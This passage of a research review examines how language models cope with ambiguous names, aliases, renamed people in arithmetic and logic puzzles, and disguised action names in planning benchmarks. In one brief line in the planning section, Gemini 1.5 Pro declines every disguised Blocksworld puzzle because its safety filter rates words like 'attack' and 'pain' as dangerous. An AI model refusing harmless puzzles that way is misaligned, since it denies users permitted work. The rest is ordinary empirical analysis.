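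Endings such as "-olol" are usually reliable, so a model that relies on them can score higher without anyone noticing the shortcut. Misleading names expose it. *New Snow Tablets* is the name of a Chinese medicine, and *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) finds that models rely too heavily on names when they identify the ingredients of such medicines. A model that doesn't know an alias can't connect the name to the drug, but here the model treats the name as a description and answers without identifying the drug.

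### People whose names resemble other things

A model has to recognise that a word is a name before it can link it to a person. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested this with AmBench, a set of about 12,000 real but uncommon human names. Each is one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. Adomite, for example, is a surname, while adamite is a mineral. They put each name into five short texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing, such as one about finding traces of Adomite at a work site, and asked 12 models to list the personal information in the text.

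Pham and colleagues measured recall, the share of human names that a model found. Most models scored above 96% on 200 popular American first names. Recall dropped by 20–40% on average for ambiguous names, but it varied widely by type. GPT-5 found 87% of the names that resembled places and 12% of those that resembled minerals. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall recall for ambiguous names, at 87%, but it also invented names more often than any other model.

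People also had trouble with the ambiguous names. In a survey, 204 untrained volunteers identified 97% of the popular names as human, but only 66% of the ambiguous ones and 33% of those that resembled minerals. The survey concentrated on names that models often got wrong, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. They suggest that many errors come from the design of the texts, which were written to allow both readings. A model that takes Adomite for a mineral has guessed wrong about an unfamiliar word, but it hasn't necessarily misread the sentence. Pham and colleagues object that models often left a name out of their answers, whereas a person would at least notice that it was some kind of name.

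When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider that odd words might be names, and gave it one worked example, its recall rose from 78% to 95%. Two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, reached 92–93% without any hint, so the original drop is a poor guide to how current models perform.

People with such names can lose privacy when their names are missed. The researchers also tested Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its model Claude without revealing who took part. In simulated conversations where a user asked Claude to paraphrase a text, Clio's summaries included 3.9% of the ambiguous names. When the user also asked Claude to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the figure rose to 18.2%. The summaries included 7.6% of popular names in both conditions, mostly because some, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

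### Two people with the same name

An entity can have several names, and it can also share a name with other entities. Medieval sources about the Mongol Empire and its neighbours contain many examples of both. Writers recorded the same ruler in different languages and scripts, and two different women appear as Oghul Qaimish. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 396 pairs of names for 84 historical people. A model has to decide whether the two names in a pair refer to the same person, or answer that the evidence is insufficient.

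For 160 of the pairs, the researchers added short descriptions from historical sources, covering details such as dates, family and office. Their first version reused the same description for every mention of a person, so a model could identify a match from the repeated text. They discarded that version and required separate evidence for each side of a pair. The descriptions also couldn't include a person's other names or state that two mentions referred to the same person.

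On the 108 of these pairs reserved for the final test, the evidence raised accuracy by 13 to 94 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain is inflated by a low starting score. The model that gained 94 points must have started at 6% or lower, while guessing would have scored about 50% because half of the pairs were matches. It had most likely declined to answer nearly every question, which the scoring counts as a failure.

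The same caution applies to the benchmark's most striking result, which comes from five pairs of identical names belonging to different people. Given only the names, five models got none of the 25 decisions right. With the evidence, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. The score of zero doesn't reveal much about the models' reasoning, because identical names alone don't indicate that the people are different. The 24 correct answers are more informative, since they show that the models could set aside an exact name match when the evidence contradicted it.

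Qwen3-8B, the only small open model of the five, judged the pairs both with names and from the descriptions alone. It correctly told ten pairs of people apart without the names, but treated each pair as one person when the names were restored. The descriptions hadn't changed, so the names must have caused the errors. This is closer to a failure of reading than anything in RedirectQA, because the model had the information it needed and had already used it correctly.

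### Mentions of one entity inside a model

A model's answers alone can't establish whether it represents "Farrokh Bulsara" and "Freddie Mercury" as one person, so *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines activations instead. Using mentions of many entities, it measures whether activations for the same entity cluster together and stay apart from those for other entities. A model that handles both aliases and shared names well should group an entity's various names together and keep two people called Oghul Qaimish separate.

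Earlier work on BERT by Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues, *事前学習済み言語モデルによるエンティティの概念化*, found that about 70% of entities formed a cluster completely separate from all others. This is some evidence that BERT distinguishes entities, not just strings. But mentions of the same entity often share words and appear in texts on the same subject, and either could make their activations similar.

### Recognising a name, knowing its bearer and tracking a role

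The story about Bulsara and Daniel can be used to test each ability separately.

| Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Which people does the story mention? | Recognise "Farrokh Bulsara" as a person's name |
| By what name is Bulsara better known? | Know whom the name refers to |
| Who had the novel on Wednesday? | Track who lent and who borrowed |
| Which rock singer lent the novel? | Know whom the name refers to and track the roles |

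AmBench tests whether a model recognises names, while RedirectQA and the drug-name tests depend mainly on what it has learned about the named entities. None of them measures whether the model can identify who did what in a passage, so a low score on any of them is weak evidence that it tracks roles poorly.

If a model gets the last question wrong, an experimenter can state in the story that the two names belong to the same person: "Farrokh Bulsara, better known as Freddie Mercury, lent Daniel a novel." If the model then answers correctly, it had probably lacked that knowledge or failed to use it. If it answers "Daniel", it has confused the lender with the borrower. Stories with renamed characters need a similar check that the model recognizes each new name as a person's name. A model that treats "Adomite" as a mineral is unlikely to name Adomite as the borrower, even if it follows the plot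 well.

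## Arithmetic and logic puzzles with new names and role titles

A well-made puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. If Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and has 12 left, he gave Denny 8, and the answer would be the same if Jason were called Douglas. Knowing about real people called Jason doesn't help. If accuracy drops when the names change, lost background knowledge is therefore an unlikely reason, although it complicated the results on quiz questions and aliases. The model may still have memorised the original puzzle, have trouble with an unfamiliar name, or lose track of who did what.

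### School problems turned into templates

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,800 school arithmetic problems that developers have long used to compare models. Because it is public, a model may have seen the test questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of these questions into templates, with slots for the numbers and for the names of people, places, foods and currencies. Rules kept each problem solvable, for example by requiring a whole-number answer. The researchers filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

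Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, none newer than 2024. All but two always chose the most probable next token, so any change in their answers came from the changed text and not from chance. Most models scored lower on the new versions of the questions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% on the original questions to an average of 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training.

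When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, the models' average scores stayed close to the original ones. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores more and made them vary more between versions, and changing both had the largest effect. The paper gives no exact figures for changing names alone.

New names did change individual answers. The researchers argue that if a model understands a problem, it should solve every renamed version, and if it fails the original, it should fail the renamed versions too. But Gemma2-9B solved some original problems and got some of their renamed versions wrong, and other models showed a similar pattern.

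These errors aren't necessarily about roles. The prompt for every question began with eight worked examples. Three name nobody, and only the lollipop problem, about Jason and Denny, names two people. If the test questions are similar, most of them give a model little opportunity to confuse one person with another, and it is more likely to attach a number to the wrong quantity or make an arithmetic mistake.

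The variation between versions is also smaller than the range of scores suggests. With names and numbers both changed, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, but the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was only 3.0 points. The highest and lowest of 50 random draws usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of that size is not unusual. If the model had had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, matching its average score on the new versions, the standard deviation would have been 4.1 points. Its actual scores varied less, presumably because it solved some questions in almost every version and others in almost none.

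### The same questions, counted differently

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether these drops could be due to chance by comparing each model's 50 new scores with its original score. They found a significant difference for nearly every model they tested this way. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the original score is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant if one accepts this objection, but they reject the assumptions behind it.

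Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the main test again on 20 of the open models. Their analysis starts from the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. A model that can't handle percentages may fail all 50 versions of a problem about discounts, which reveals one weakness and not 50. The researchers therefore used a mixed model, a kind of regression that gives every question its own level of difficulty:

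log-odds of a correct answer = a + u + b × V

Here a is the language model's general level, and u is an adjustment for the particular question, positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. V is 0 for the original wording and 1 for a new version. The number b, which is the same for all questions, measures how much a new version helps or hurts after the adjustment for difficulty.

An odds ratio is easier to interpret than b. For the small model phi-2, it was 0.23. If phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving a question in its original form, its odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying 4 by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92 to 1 on the altered version, or a chance of about 48%.

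To check how much the result depended on the choice of questions, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from the 100 templates, allowing repeats, and recalculated b. They did this 2,000 times for each model. If almost all the recalculated values showed an effect in the same direction, the effect probably didn't come from a few unusual questions. They called an effect significant if fewer than 2.5% of the values showed the opposite direction, which corresponds to the usual 5% threshold.

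By this standard, scores changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models. Twenty tests at a 5% threshold will produce one false alarm on average, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

This is weaker evidence against the original study than it may appear. With only 100 original questions, the significance test could easily miss a real loss of several points. Mathstral-7B's loss of 6.9 points was significant, but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's loss of 6.7 was not. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. Because all the models answered the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 separate results would be. Still, the new versions were probably somewhat harder for most of these models.

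The rerun casts more doubt on individual scores. Gemma-7b had the largest drop of any model in the original results, from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the rerun it went from 48.0% to 47.7%. The original results also list 25.6% on the new versions for Gemma-7b's instruction-tuned variant, although the two models differ by 24.5 points on the full GSM8K test. The two variants of Llama3-8B also have identical scores in the original results, and one of them appears to gain 13.6 points from the changes. These may be copying errors. Długosz and colleagues think that different model releases and small differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

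### Larger numbers and other prompts

The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets. At the size where the sets differed most, the share of numbers below that size was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. A gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers but concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

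They had also checked whether arithmetic errors could explain the drop. Of the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem needs four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for about two points of the drop, a substantial part for a model that lost 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 in the rerun.

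To account for number size, Długosz and colleagues scored each question by summing the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so each extra digit in a number adds about one to the score. They then added this score to the regression. The table shows the eight models whose drop was significant before this adjustment. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the new versions were no harder.

| Model | Points lost | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant |
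|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight effects were no longer significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, number size seems to explain a good part of the drop. For gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, the odds ratios barely changed, and the effect mostly became harder to distinguish from chance.

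The researchers also rewrote the solutions to the eight worked examples in four ways. One version used plainer wording, and another sorted each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In the other two, the model wrote a short program, with or without such headings, and a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four prompts.

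Phi-2 still did worse on the new questions with both kinds of written solution, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler program format, it scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new ones. This suggests that phi-2 could usually set up a new problem but often miscalculated the answer.

The results for gemma-2b bear more directly on binding. With plainer wording, the model scored 21.0% on the original questions and 10.9% on the new ones. With the headings, it scored 12.0% and 14.5%. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the headings helped the model keep track of which value belonged to which object, but the gap closed mainly because the score on the original questions fell by 9 points, while the score on the new ones rose by less than 4. Accuracy of about one question in eight is also little evidence of how the model tracks anything.

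Changing the prompt can also cause failures. Llama-3-8B scored 55.0% on the original questions with the standard prompt but only 21.0% with plainer wording, and it often gave no answer. The lack of a significant drop on the altered questions with the plainer prompt therefore isn't a sign of better reasoning.

Names and numbers changed together, so none of these results isolates the effect of names. They cover open models from 2024 or earlier with at most 27 billion parameters, and newer models lose less accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a random sample of 1,000 new versions and their originals. Kutakh chose this small model because it was cheap and likely to make more mistakes than the best ones. When reasoning in words, the model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the new versions. The new names are unlikely to have lowered its score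 by more than 1.3 points, unless the new numbers made the problems easier.

Haiku failed 18 new versions after solving the originals, and solved 5 after failing the originals. If the pairs were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 times. But the sample contained about ten versions of each template, so one awkward template could account for several failures. In one template, a man called Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which is hard for anyone to interpret. When Haiku solved problems by writing a single program, it failed 9 of the 11 new versions of this template, and only 31 of all 1,000 pairs went from right to wrong. A few badly worded templates can therefore affect the result more than the names do.

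### Names in the worked examples

Changing the names in a prompt's worked examples can change a model's answer to the question that follows, even though those names should matter even less than the names in the question itself. *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt in which one worked example was the lollipop problem and the question was about bread sales at a bakery. Flan-T5-XL wrongly answered 40 when the example used the name Jason, but correctly answered 10 after the researchers replaced the male names in the worked examples with Douglas.

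To measure such effects, the researchers tested sets of 200 first names on two small, older models, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J. They put each name into the worked examples, the question or both. The tests included GSM8K, a set of family-relation puzzles called CLUTRR, and several tasks from bAbI, a collection of very short stories. In one story, Alice has the ball and goes to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the ball is.

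On the bAbI tasks, with names replaced in both places, the worst name lowered Flan-T5-XL's score by 2.7 points and the best names raised it by 8.0. A typical name had a smaller effect. On GSM8K, the best names raised scores by 0.8 points and the worst lowered them by 0.4 on the final test questions.

Part of the largest gain had little to do with the choice of name. On the task where the best names added 8.0 points, even the worst name added 2.6. The original prompts used several names, while the altered ones repeated a single name in all the examples, which may have made them easier to follow. The 8.0 figure also comes from a majority vote among answers obtained with ten good names, and voting alone can raise accuracy.

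Some of the effect depended on the particular name. The names that Goodarzi and colleagues found best on one set of questions also raised accuracy on another. The bad names were less consistent. On the family puzzles, the worst name lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on the first set but did not lower it on the second. The researchers checked how common the names were, how many tokens they needed and how predictable they made the prompt, but none of these explained the results.

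A much larger effect appears when the name in the example is famous. The best-known puzzle about the conjunction fallacy describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Readers decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

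Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave models this puzzle with its correct solution as a worked example, followed by one of 500 new questions of the same kind. They then rewrote the example to be about a man called Bob. They tested nine models, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy on the new questions fell significantly in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

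Some of the losses were large. Without the instruction, Mistral Large had a net loss of 53.6 points, solving 286 questions only when the example was about Linda and 18 only when it was about Bob. GPT-4o showed no significant change without the instruction and lost 8.4 points with it. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Since the questions stayed the same, the models can't have confused anyone's role in them. Most likely, the name "Linda" led the models to draw on training text about the fallacy and apply it to the new question. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that explicit hints, such as the name of the fallacy, also raised accuracy. A familiar name in the example can evidently work much like a hint. However, rewriting the example around Bob may have changed more than the name, so the name may not account for the whole loss in accuracy.

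Familiar names can also lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 questions about celebrities, such as whether Taylor Swift's first show on a future tour is more likely to be a flop, or to be a flop on a tour that goes on to sell over a million tickets. When they replaced the celebrity with an unknown person and gave no worked examples or other help, seven of the nine models improved significantly, with GPT-4o gaining 16 points. The effect was less reliable with other prompts, and 19 of the 54 comparisons across all six kinds of prompt were significant. The celebrity's fame makes the second option sound plausible, so models are less likely to choose it wrongly when the person is unknown.

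### Knights and knaves under other names

A family puzzle depends more on roles. Suppose Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also a sister, but a model that copies the number from the text will answer two. Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) called this kind of problem *Alice in Wonderland*. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a basic question that language models got wrong. In a renaming test, a placeholder such as PERSON-1 would hide Alice's gender, so the answer could be two or three.

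Xie and colleagues chose puzzles without this difficulty. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the task is to work out who is which. Suppose Emily says, "Daniel is a knave," and Daniel says, "We are both knights." If Emily were a knave, her statement would be false, so Daniel would be a knight. His statement would then be true, which would make Emily a knight, a contradiction. So Emily is a knight, her statement is true, and Daniel is a knave.

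In logical notation, let E mean that Emily is a knight and D that Daniel is. A person is a knight exactly when his or her statement is true, so the puzzle becomes

(E ⇔ not D) and (D ⇔ (E and D)).

Of the four possible combinations, only E true and D false satisfies both parts. The reader has to infer each person's role in the puzzle, and the logic doesn't depend on the names or titles.

This lets researchers change the wording and the logic separately. The table applies several of the study's changes to Emily and Daniel's puzzle.

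| Change | First speaker | Second speaker | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Emily: "Daniel is a knave" | Daniel: "We are both knights" | Emily is a knight, Daniel a knave |
| Uncommon names | Ondine: "Caspian is a knave" | Caspian: "We are both knights" | Ondine is a knight, Caspian a knave |
| New titles | Emily: "Daniel is a sinner" | Daniel: "We are both saints" | Emily is a saint, Daniel a sinner |
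| Swapped titles (knights lie) | Emily: "Daniel is a knight" | Daniel: "We are both knaves" | Emily is a knave, Daniel a knight |
| New logic | Emily: "If I am a knight, so is Daniel" | Daniel: "We are both knights" | Both are knights |

The researchers also changed the order of the statements. A computer program generated the puzzles, checked that each had exactly one solution, and made sure that a change to the logic also changed the solution.

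To measure how far a model depends on having seen a puzzle, they defined a memorisation score:

score = accuracy × (1 − c)

The score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but gets wrong after the change. It equals the model's original accuracy times (1 − c), where c is the share of the originally solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those after the change, c is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

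A low score can mean either that a model still solves the puzzles after they are changed or that it solved none to begin with, so Xie and colleagues also check accuracy. A high score shows that small changes disrupt a model, but this doesn't prove memorisation, because they may also disrupt a model that reasons unreliably. The score also doesn't count puzzles that the model solves only after the change.

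The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles for each group size. Some versions learned from the answers alone and others from step-by-step solutions. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all the training puzzles with three or five people. On training puzzles with eight people, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, which means that the answers to about half the puzzles went from right to wrong after a change.

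Changes to the logic hurt the models' performance more than uncommon names or new role titles did. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could understand the same puzzle in different words, but memorisation could also explain it, because the correct solution stays the same when only the wording changes. A model that recognises the puzzle and remembers "first speaker honest, second speaker lying" will answer correctly without any reasoning when the speakers are renamed Ondine and Caspian, but the same remembered answer will be wrong when the logic changes.

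Better evidence of reasoning comes from puzzles the models had not seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, which memorised answers can't explain. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no solution steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. It evidently memorised puzzles and learned to solve them at the same time.

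Models have also improved since most of these tests. Without fine-tuning, ordinary models in the study solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person puzzles. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles. These puzzles used common names and the usual titles, so the scores don't show how well o1 would handle different ones.

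### When knights lie

Swapping the titles had by far the largest effect. The stated rule in these puzzles is that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth, and the characters use the words in that sense. The fine-tuned models got almost none of these puzzles right. Llama3-8B had a memorisation score of about 0.8, which means it solved at least 80% of the original training puzzles and failed nearly all of them after the swap.

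With three people, a model that assigned the titles at random would be right one time in eight. Models that were simply confused about who was lying would probably have scored better than these did. A score close to zero suggests that the models repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

The simplest such mistake is to reverse every title. A model might correctly work out that Emily tells the truth and Daniel lies, but then call Emily a knight because that is the usual title for a truth-teller. The study counts an answer as correct only if every title is right, so this model would score zero even though it had tracked the roles perfectly. A model that had memorized the answer to the original puzzle would give the same reply without working through the new one.

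A model might instead ignore the new definition and read the whole puzzle with the usual meanings. Emily and Daniel's puzzle would then have no solution, because if knights tell the truth, no combination of knights and knaves fits the statements "Daniel is a knight" and "We are both knaves". Such a model would misunderstand what the characters said, not just choose the wrong word at the end.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the models were biased towards treating knights as good and therefore truthful. They call the swap "somewhat adversarial", although the puzzle remains valid and unambiguous, and they focus on the other changes. The saint-and-sinner test doesn't reveal this bias, because all six new pairs of titles make the good character the truthful one. A model could ignore the definition and still guess correctly that saints are honest. Some of the pairs, such as pioneer and laggard,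 have less to do with honesty, which would make this guess harder.

Fine-tuning probably strengthened the habit. Knights told the truth in every training puzzle, so the models could solve the puzzles without using the sentence that defined the titles. Models trained on quiz questions had similarly learned to predict familiar names as answers. Here too, a model may have been able to learn to use the definition, but its training didn't require it.

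The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence of failed role tracking, but they do show that a model can disregard what a text says about a word if the word already has a strong meaning. It would help separate these possibilities to ask who is lying, so that the answer doesn't need a title, or to call the two groups "blicks" and "dorps", which have no usual meaning. A model that succeeds with blicks and dorps but fails when knights lie can follow the roles but is misled by the usual meaning of "knight". Planning problems allow a similar comparison, because researchers have tested them with both misleading and meaningless names for the actions.

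## Planning problems with renamed actions

In a planning problem, a model has to find a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The text gives each action's requirements and effects, so the problem can be solved even if every action has a strange name. The puzzle in which knights lie redefined only two familiar words, while planning tests replace a whole vocabulary, sometimes with misleading words and sometimes with meaningless ones.

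### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks on a table with one hand. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, stacking it on another block and unstacking it from another block. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the Blocksworld test with the actions and relations renamed. "Pick up" becomes "attack" and "on" becomes "craves", while the rules stay the same. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a full list of the original and new names. Here is one action in both vocabularies.

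| | Ordinary words | Disguised words |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block A | Attack object a |
| What must be true first | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province object a, planet object a, harmony |
| What becomes true | The hand is holding A | Pain object a |
| What becomes false | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province object a, planet object a, harmony |

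Suppose B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The plan is to unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C and stack C on B. In the disguised version, b craves c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The plan becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b."

Translating the first plan with the key gives the second, so the condition for renamed people, f(p(x)) = p(f(x)), applies here too. Conventional planning programs meet it automatically. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of the puzzles that Valmeekam and colleagues used, in about a quarter of a second each, with or without the renaming.

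This disguise renames the actions and relations and leaves the participants as "object a" and "object b". If a test instead changes Emily's name to Sarah, a reader still knows what lending is and who ends up with the novel. In the disguised puzzle, the reader has to work out from the rules that "object a craves object b" means object a is on top of object b. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn roles from stated rules alone.

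The disguised description is also more explicit than the ordinary one. It lists every change an action makes, while the ordinary one leaves out changes that any reader would infer, such as that a block in the hand is no longer on the table.

### Early failures and the first reasoning models

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) calls the "attack" and "craves" vocabulary "deceptive disguising" because the words already have meanings unrelated to blocks. For about two years, models did very badly on problems that used these words.

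Valmeekam and colleagues gave ten models 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, the most of any model, but only 0.8% of the disguised ones. Even with a worked example in the prompt, no model solved as many as 5% of the disguised puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answers because its safety filter rated a puzzle about attacks and pain as possibly dangerous.

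Adding the key to the prompt helped only a little, with GPT-4 solving 10% of the disguised puzzles compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that such models mostly retrieve likely answers instead of reasoning. But their standard prompt asked for "just" the actions in the plan. This left a model little room to work through a puzzle, and disguised puzzles need more working out than ordinary ones.

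o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It took an average of 40 seconds on the first kind and 83 on the second. To find out whether it had already seen the published disguise, the researchers replaced the words with new random strings, so that "pick up" became "u64y1a9apusmslxb". The score fell to 37.3% and the average time rose to 111 seconds. Because they also changed the format of the prompt, the new names may not account for the whole of this further drop. The model also declared 11.5% of these puzzles impossible, although all of them had solutions.

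The effect extends beyond blocks to logistics problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of a newly disguised set.

Models that aren't trained to reason also improve when they do more work on a plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro check each action in its own plan against the stated rules and try again if it found a mistake. This raised its score on ordinary Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%. So at least some early failures came from answering without checking the plan, even when the names were familiar.

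### New tasks with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test and have since extended it to models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include running an elevator, coordinating planetary rovers and playing the box-pushing game Sokoban. The Blocksworld puzzles in PlanBench need at most 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps.

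The researchers then made a second version of each task, replacing all the names, including object names, with random strings. Each model had one attempt at each task, and a separate program checked whether the plan worked. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
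| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner in the comparison, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the original tasks than Scorpion Maidu and came within three tasks of its total on the disguised ones.

A model's score on the original tasks poorly predicts how much its score will drop when random strings replace the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of original tasks, but with random strings Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 fewer and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer tasks in all eight domains, with the largest drop in Blocksworld, from 19 to 3.

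Differences of a few tasks may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks with random strings than with real words, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks, but random strings are unlikely to have made these tasks easier. GPT-5's drop is less likely to be due to chance, because its score fell in every domain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Part of the increase may come from the random strings, which take more tokens than common words.

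A model might also recognise a familiar domain despite the new names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the domains from their structure. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid in which an agent pushes things, although every name was a random string. It never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, its performance should have dropped much more in those four than in the ones it recognised.

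| Domains | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) | 141 | 134 |

It lost seven tasks in each group. The comparison is imperfect because the domains differ in other ways, and a model may draw on something it has seen before without mentioning it. Still, the comparison makes recognition an unlikely explanation for most of the 231 solved tasks. Even when the model recognises a domain, it has to use the rules to work out which random string stands for which action, and then find a plan for a task it has never seen.

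### Twenty vocabularies for one puzzle

Random strings remove the meaning of the original names, while words like "attack" and "craves" replace it with a different meaning. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, compared both kinds of renaming. They rewrote 300 four-block Blocksworld puzzles in 15 vocabularies, then added five more vocabularies to test their first impressions. They mainly studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that solved 96% of the puzzles in ordinary words.

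With real words as substitutes, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 48%. The table shows half of the vocabularies.

| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5 |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5 |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7 |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14 |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27 |
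| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29 |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33 |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47 |
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48 |
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65 |

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that new action names do the most harm when they are related to each other. Someone who reads "plant", "nurture", "prune" and "harvest" expects the actions to follow the order they would in a garden, which competes with the stated rules. Unrelated words such as "illuminate" and "divest" don't create this expectation.

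The results only partly fit this idea. The cooking vocabulary is the most coherent, since the researchers also named its relations after cooking ("plated", "marinated"), yet the model solved 27% of those puzzles. In the gardening version, only the actions came from gardening, and the relations had unconnected names such as "crystal" and "vortex".

Another possible cause is that some of the words normally mean nearly the opposite of the actions they stand for. "Release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down. "Plant" and "harvest" are also reversed, because planting puts something into the ground and harvesting takes it out. A model that slips back into the usual meanings will choose exactly the wrong action, much as it would call a liar a knave after being told that liars are knights. However, this doesn't explain the low score for "open" and "connect", since "connect" is a reasonable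 word for stacking.

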